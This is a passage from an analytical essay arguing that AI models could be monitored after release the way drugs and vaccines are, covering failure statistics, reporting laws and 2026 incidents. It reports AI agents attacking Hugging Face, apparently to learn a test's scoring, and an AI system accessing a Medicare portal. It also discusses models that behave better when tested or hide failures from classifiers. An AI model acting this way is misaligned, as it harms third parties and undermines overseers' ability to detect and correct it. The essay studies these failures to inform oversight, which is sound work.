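The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, which is usually reasonable for vaccines because one child's seizure does not cause another's. AI failures, however, often share a cause. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards can spread through an online forum, a business customer can run the same faulty template 500 times overnight, and agents that read one another's messages can copy a harmful plan. Xie argues that analysts should treat a deployed model's interactions as a dependent process, since each prompt may depend on earlier answers, but Lindon and Kallus assume that the counts in separate periods are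 independent.

With the perfect detector and 10 failures expected a day, the developer's test signals on the first day if there are at least 20 failures. If the failures are independent, this happens by chance 0.35% of the time. If they come in groups of five, with two groups a day on average, the expected number is still 10, but four groups are enough for an alarm. That happens 14% of the time, about 41 times as often. Over all 200 days, roughly half of the harmless runs would signal, instead of 5%.

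The variance inflation factor measures this effect. It is the average of the squared group sizes divided by the average group size, so it is 5 when every group has five failures. A few very large groups affect it more than many small ones. If 99 groups in 100 have one failure and the other has 100, the average size is 1.99, the average squared size is 101, and the factor is about 51.

Dividing the LLR by this factor at least approximately restores the false-alarm rate but delays detection. With a factor of 51, a doubling would take about 47 days to trigger a signal instead of one.

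Counting episodes works better than counting individual failures. With the same mixture, 10 failures a day correspond to about five episodes, and a burst of 100 linked failures counts as one episode. If the episodes are independent of each other, the Poisson test is valid again, and it detects a doubling in the number of episodes in about two days.

The developer must decide in advance what counts as one episode, for example all failures within 24 hours that come from the same account, from nearly identical prompts or from the same software fault. If analysts choose how to group failures after an alarm, they can make almost any alarm disappear. Counting episodes also hides growth in their size, such as when a fault that used to affect 100 tasks now affects 10,000. The developer can track size separately, and a single very large episode is reason enough to investigate without a statistical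 test.

### What developers publish about their alerts

Developers have published estimates of how common some problems are, but little about how their live monitoring performs. OpenAI's figures imply that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes on each would take about 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI did not say how many such conversations human reviewers read. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million stored conversations, but the analysis was not a record of alarms.

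To judge a monitoring system, outsiders would need to know how many flags it raises each day, what share people review and how many of the reviewed flags are real. They would also need to know when the classifier changed and how long each alarm took to get a response. Vaccine researchers publish much of the equivalent information. For the flu vaccine, anyone can recalculate the alarm from the weekly numbers of doses, seizures and expected seizures, and the VSD's audit reported its false signals as well as the real one.

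AI in medicine has a similar gap. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools include a plan for surveillance after release.

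## The argument for copying drug safety surveillance, premise by premise

Before chatbots became common, medical researchers proposed monitoring algorithms the way regulators monitor drugs. In 2021 Peter Embí, a physician who studies medical data systems, suggested the name algorithmovigilance. Embí (2024) defines it as the study of the adverse effects of algorithms in health care, including how to watch for and prevent them, and compares it to monitoring the effects of drugs. His main reason, quoted by the Regenstrief Institute, a medical research center, is that an algorithm performs differently when the data, the setting or the people using it change, so a tool that helped patients at first may later harm them.

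Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, list five practices to copy: studies after approval, case reports, a shared vocabulary, tests of causation, and published lists of known adverse events. They argue that AI is more like drugs than it seems, because doctors widely prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

Tests of causation are easier for AI than for drugs. A doctor may stop a drug to see whether a reaction goes away, and occasionally gives it again to see whether the reaction returns. A developer can rerun a failed task thousands of times and remove one component at a time until the failure stops, without putting a patient at risk. The frequency categories used for adverse events would need to change, however. Drug labels call a side effect very rare if it affects fewer than 1 user in 10,000. By that standard,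 a failure in 1 of every 11,000 tasks would be very rare, but a model that handles 10 million tasks a day would fail this way about 900 times a day.

Bommasani and colleagues make a similar case for the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that a system for reporting adverse events would alert regulators to harms nobody had thought to specify, and would cost companies little because they would pay only when something went wrong. They say it should complement controlled trials and large studies. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) goes further and argues that outside bodies should do the monitoring. It cites counts of documented AI incidents, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. Without a count of uses, we can't tell from these figures whether AI became more dangerous per use.

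None of these researchers sets the argument out as a list, but it needs five premises:

1. Some harms appear only in wide use. This is almost certainly true, because no affordable test can rule out a failure that occurs once in a million tasks.
2. Somebody can count the uses and the harms. Developers can count uses almost exactly, but they can count harms only where the log or a later complaint shows them.
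3. Analysts can tell an excess from coincidence. They can do so when people check the flagged cases and the comparison group is sound, and often cannot otherwise.
4. Whoever sees the data reports what it shows.
5. A signal brings action in time to prevent further harm.

The first three premises mostly concern method. The last two depend on who holds the records and who has the power to act, and the comparison with vaccines is weakest there.

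### Who holds the records

The health plans in the VSD do not make the vaccines they monitor. A manufacturer cannot choose the background rate, exclude a site from the analysis or hold back a result. The separation is incomplete because the plans give the vaccines and the CDC, which runs the VSD, recommends them, but neither loses sales if a vaccine turns out to be harmful.

Vaccine manufacturers hold some of the evidence, because doctors and patients report suspected harms to them, and the law requires them to pass these reports on to regulators. Regulators can check the reports against records that the manufacturers don't control. Most AI models have no such second source. The developer keeps the logs, builds the classifier, defines what counts as an event, and decides how many flags people will read and what to publish. Each of these choices can lower the number of reported events without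 anyone making a false statement.

Suppose one developer's model has 200 serious failures a month, and its staff read 1% of the flagged transcripts and find about two of the failures. A second developer's model has 20, and its staff read every flagged transcript and find them all. If both report honestly, the first developer's model has ten times as many failures but a tenth as many reports. A duty to report only known failures therefore gives developers a reason not to look for them. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring developers to report the share of flagged transcripts they reviewed.

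Williams and Scurrell argue that developers cannot adequately evaluate their own products because companies want to launch, their testers tend to imagine failures that would affect people like themselves, and tests before release are occasional while use is continuous. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of organizations, and only 9% of small firms, monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Without this monitoring, many companies would have nothing to report.

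Their argument is mostly about incentives, though, and does not measure how often developers hide what they find. Some developers disclose a great deal, as OpenAI did about the flattering GPT-4o update, but in that case users had already posted the evidence online. Such disclosures are weak evidence of how a company handles failures that only its own staff can see.

Legal duties to report may not be enough either. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is compulsory, including for reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best when companies and regulators both want to fix the problem, or when the law protects those who report. Their example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

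A regulator could instead audit the developer's work. Suppose an outsider rereads 300 flagged transcripts that the developer dismissed as harmless and finds no real failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the dismissed flags could still be real. If the developer dismisses 1,000 flags a day, it could be missing up to 10 real failures a day, which is every real failure in the earlier example. Lowering that limit to one a day would require rereading 3,000 transcripts, or about 250 hours of reading at five minutes each. This is feasible, but only if the outsider can draw the sample from the developer's own logs.

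### Legal duties in October 2026

The EU AI Act comes closest to the rules for medicines. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or set credit scores, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the purposes as early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust.

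It is unclear whom the two articles currently bind. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the starting date as August 2, 2026. But in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the act, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* nevertheless treats the monitoring and reporting duties as binding on makers of regulated products since August 2026. On that reading, these companies must already report on a category of system whose legal definition does not apply until August 2028.

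A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk in itself. Since August 2025, a separate rule, Article 55, has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Williams and Scurrell argue that high reporting thresholds, in both California's law and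 the EU act, are one reason why counts of AI incidents are far too low. New York's own law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law, involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Applies from August 2026, but the definition of high-risk does not yet apply |
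| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

These rules differ from VAERS, which accepts reports without any judgment about the cause. The EU act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to, so the provider must form a view about the cause before it reports. This works for a deleted database but works badly for a psychotic episode in a heavy chatbot user, where only a comparison of many cases could show whether the chatbot contributed. The rules also don't require developers to publish how many tasks their models handled, which outsiders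 would need to calculate an incident rate.

European regulators can examine AI systems directly instead of relying only on reports. After the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It can order the company to give access to its system and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent experts. If the company refuses, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers could give outsiders some of the access that the CDC has through the VSD, but only if the AI Office used them routinely, which the law does not require.

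In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, people from outside organizations who work inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Such evaluators could come closer to the role of the health plans than any reporting law does, if they can search the logs without asking permission for each query, publish without the company's consent, and keep their access after an embarrassing finding.

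Even so, evaluators inside a few large companies would not cover everyone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and finds that companies already run the basic technology for 15 of them. But this finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

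### Two incidents from 2026

The fifth premise is that a signal leads to action in time. An AI developer has a great advantage here if it notices that something is wrong, because it can withdraw a model from every user within a day, whereas nobody can take back a dose of vaccine.

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on August 26 that found about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

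OpenAI had run the agents, but the victim noticed the attack and announced it four days before OpenAI knew where it had come from. In vaccine safety terms, a spontaneous report arrived before active surveillance found anything. A company can therefore hold records without knowing what is in them, and a monitoring system that relies on logs alone misses the warnings that victims can provide.

In the second case, an AI system gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received a report in September. It is unclear how much of the delay went into discovering the access and how much into reporting it. The difference matters because legal deadlines usually start when the company learns of an incident, so a 15-day or even a 72-hour limit does not shorten the time before anyone notices.

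The laws might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died, so unless the damage was enormous, the breach would count as a critical safety incident in California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The EU act generally does not apply to testing before a product goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, and it is debatable whether a closed test that reaches a real company's systems falls under that exception. Drug law does cover testing, and during a trial in the United States the sponsor must report serious and unexpected suspected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, or 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening. A monitoring system for AI modeled on drug surveillance would do better to start with the first test that could harm an outsider than with the release.

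For an alarm to lead to action, someone must also decide what the response will be. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint on medical AI, recommends a written plan before deployment. The plan would set the alert thresholds, name the people responsible and state when to return to an older version. This is sensible because a company will have commercial reasons to keep the product running after an alarm.

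Public bodies also need staff to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that compulsory reporting of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars to run over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. In Europe, when a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

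### Models change, conceal and sometimes do great harm at once

Critics can object that AI models change too fast for surveillance. The vaccine committee changed its advice on MMRV in February 2008, more than two years after the vaccine came into use in 2005, and few AI models stay unchanged for that long.

The volume of use answers much of this objection. The VSD needed 43,353 doses to detect the seizures, and a model with 10 million tasks a day handles that many in about six minutes. For failures that appear in the log at once, surveillance can finish long before a version is replaced. The objection is sound for harms that take months to develop. Analysts would have to follow users across several versions and study a company's series of models, much as researchers study flu vaccines whose ingredients change from year to year.

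Frequent changes also make it risky to compare each version only with the previous one. Suppose a model has 10 confirmed failures a day, a new version arrives every 60 days, and each version fails 5% more often than the last. A simple test of each version against its predecessor would miss about four in five of these increases. After ten new versions, the failure rate would be 63% higher. Comparing every version with one fixed baseline would easily reveal the rise, if the users and the classifier had not changed too much.

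Another objection, which has no counterpart in medicine, is that a model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Monitoring ordinary use reduces this problem because the model has fewer clues that anyone is checking. But a model could also learn to fail in ways that the classifier does not recognize. Suppose the classifier catches all 10 of a model's daily failures, and then failures rise to 20 a day but the classifier misses 18 of them. The recorded count would fall from 10 to 2, which the developer would see as an 80% improvement.

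Developers can insert known failures to test the classifier, but these may not resemble the failures a model conceals. Independent records are better protection. Hugging Face, for example, could see the attack on its systems regardless of what the agents had written in their logs. Hospitals, banks and software companies can also record damage that the developer's classifier missed, which is another reason to collect outside reports.

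The most serious objection is that some harms are too severe to let several happen before acting. The MMRV signal appeared after roughly 19 extra seizures among VSD members, but a method that needed several attacks on a power grid before it gave a warning would be unacceptable. For such harms, surveillance cannot replace testing and limits on access before release, and Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that it should.

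Surveillance can still help by counting near misses, such as failed attempts to gain unauthorized access. This assumes that the ratio of near misses to disasters stays stable. If a more capable model raises the share of attempts that cause serious damage from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the expected damage becomes 100 times greater even if the number of attempts stays the same. A more capable model therefore needs a fresh assessment even when its record of near misses looks good.

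### Investigating single events, as aviation does

Aviation authorities look for a cause after a single crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, using flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance records to reconstruct what happened. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the Federal Aviation Administration, which belongs to that department. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules.

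Investigators can learn a lot from one event when the background rate is close to zero and they can trace the cause. The Hugging Face attack meets both conditions, and investigators need no comparison group to decide whether OpenAI's agents carried it out. AI logs may be even more useful than flight recorders, because an investigator can restart the same model from the same point and see how often the failure recurs. If it recurs in 30 of 1,000 runs, investigators can estimate from a single event that the failure rate in that situation is about 3%, but they can't estimate how often users create that situation.

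For harms that are common without AI, such as psychosis, investigating a single case can establish little, because even a complete transcript cannot show whether the person would have become ill anyway. Case investigation and statistical surveillance therefore suit different harms. Linked failures also count as one episode for statistical purposes, so the 700 agents added little statistical evidence, although they gave an investigator plenty of material.

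The METR investigation resembled an NTSB inquiry in that outsiders examined the agents' behavior and published what they found. But the NTSB can demand evidence by law, whereas an outside evaluator of an AI company usually needs the company's permission. Williams and Scurrell point out that aviation also requires independent certification before an aircraft enters service, and oversight for as long as it flies. So an investigation board would be only one part of an aviation model.

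### Political pressure on vaccine monitoring

Monitoring can still be subject to outside influence after the records leave the developer's hands. Davis lists "political safe harbor" among the conditions for a successful system, meaning that investigators can pursue a signal without outside influence and discuss it openly, with no pressure to reach a particular conclusion. He also credits the VSD's ten-year funding cycles with letting its scientists concentrate on science instead of applying for money. Davis calls these his subjective interpretations, and in 2013 he thought the CDC had protected its investigators well.

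That protection looked weaker in 2025. In June, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, which had acted on the MMRV signal in 2008. In August the administration dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez. She told a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had wanted her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which he denied.

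The pressure also affected the evidence. Davis notes that VSD studies found no association between autism and vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence. Paying physicians who report suspected vaccine injuries, as proposed in 2026, would make reports from before and after the payments hard to compare.

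A manufacturer would usually prefer fewer safety signals, while a politician who distrusts a product may prefer more. AI monitoring could face similar pressure from developers that want to protect a launch and from officials who want to favor or punish a company. Publishing the event definitions, the expected counts and the threshold for a signal before the data arrive would make such interference easier to see.

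The VSD's structure also gives it some protection. Each health plan keeps its own records, so new leaders at the CDC cannot alter them, though the agency can still decide which questions to fund and what to publish. The FDA's plan to move Sentinel's data onto one central platform would remove part of that protection from drug surveillance.
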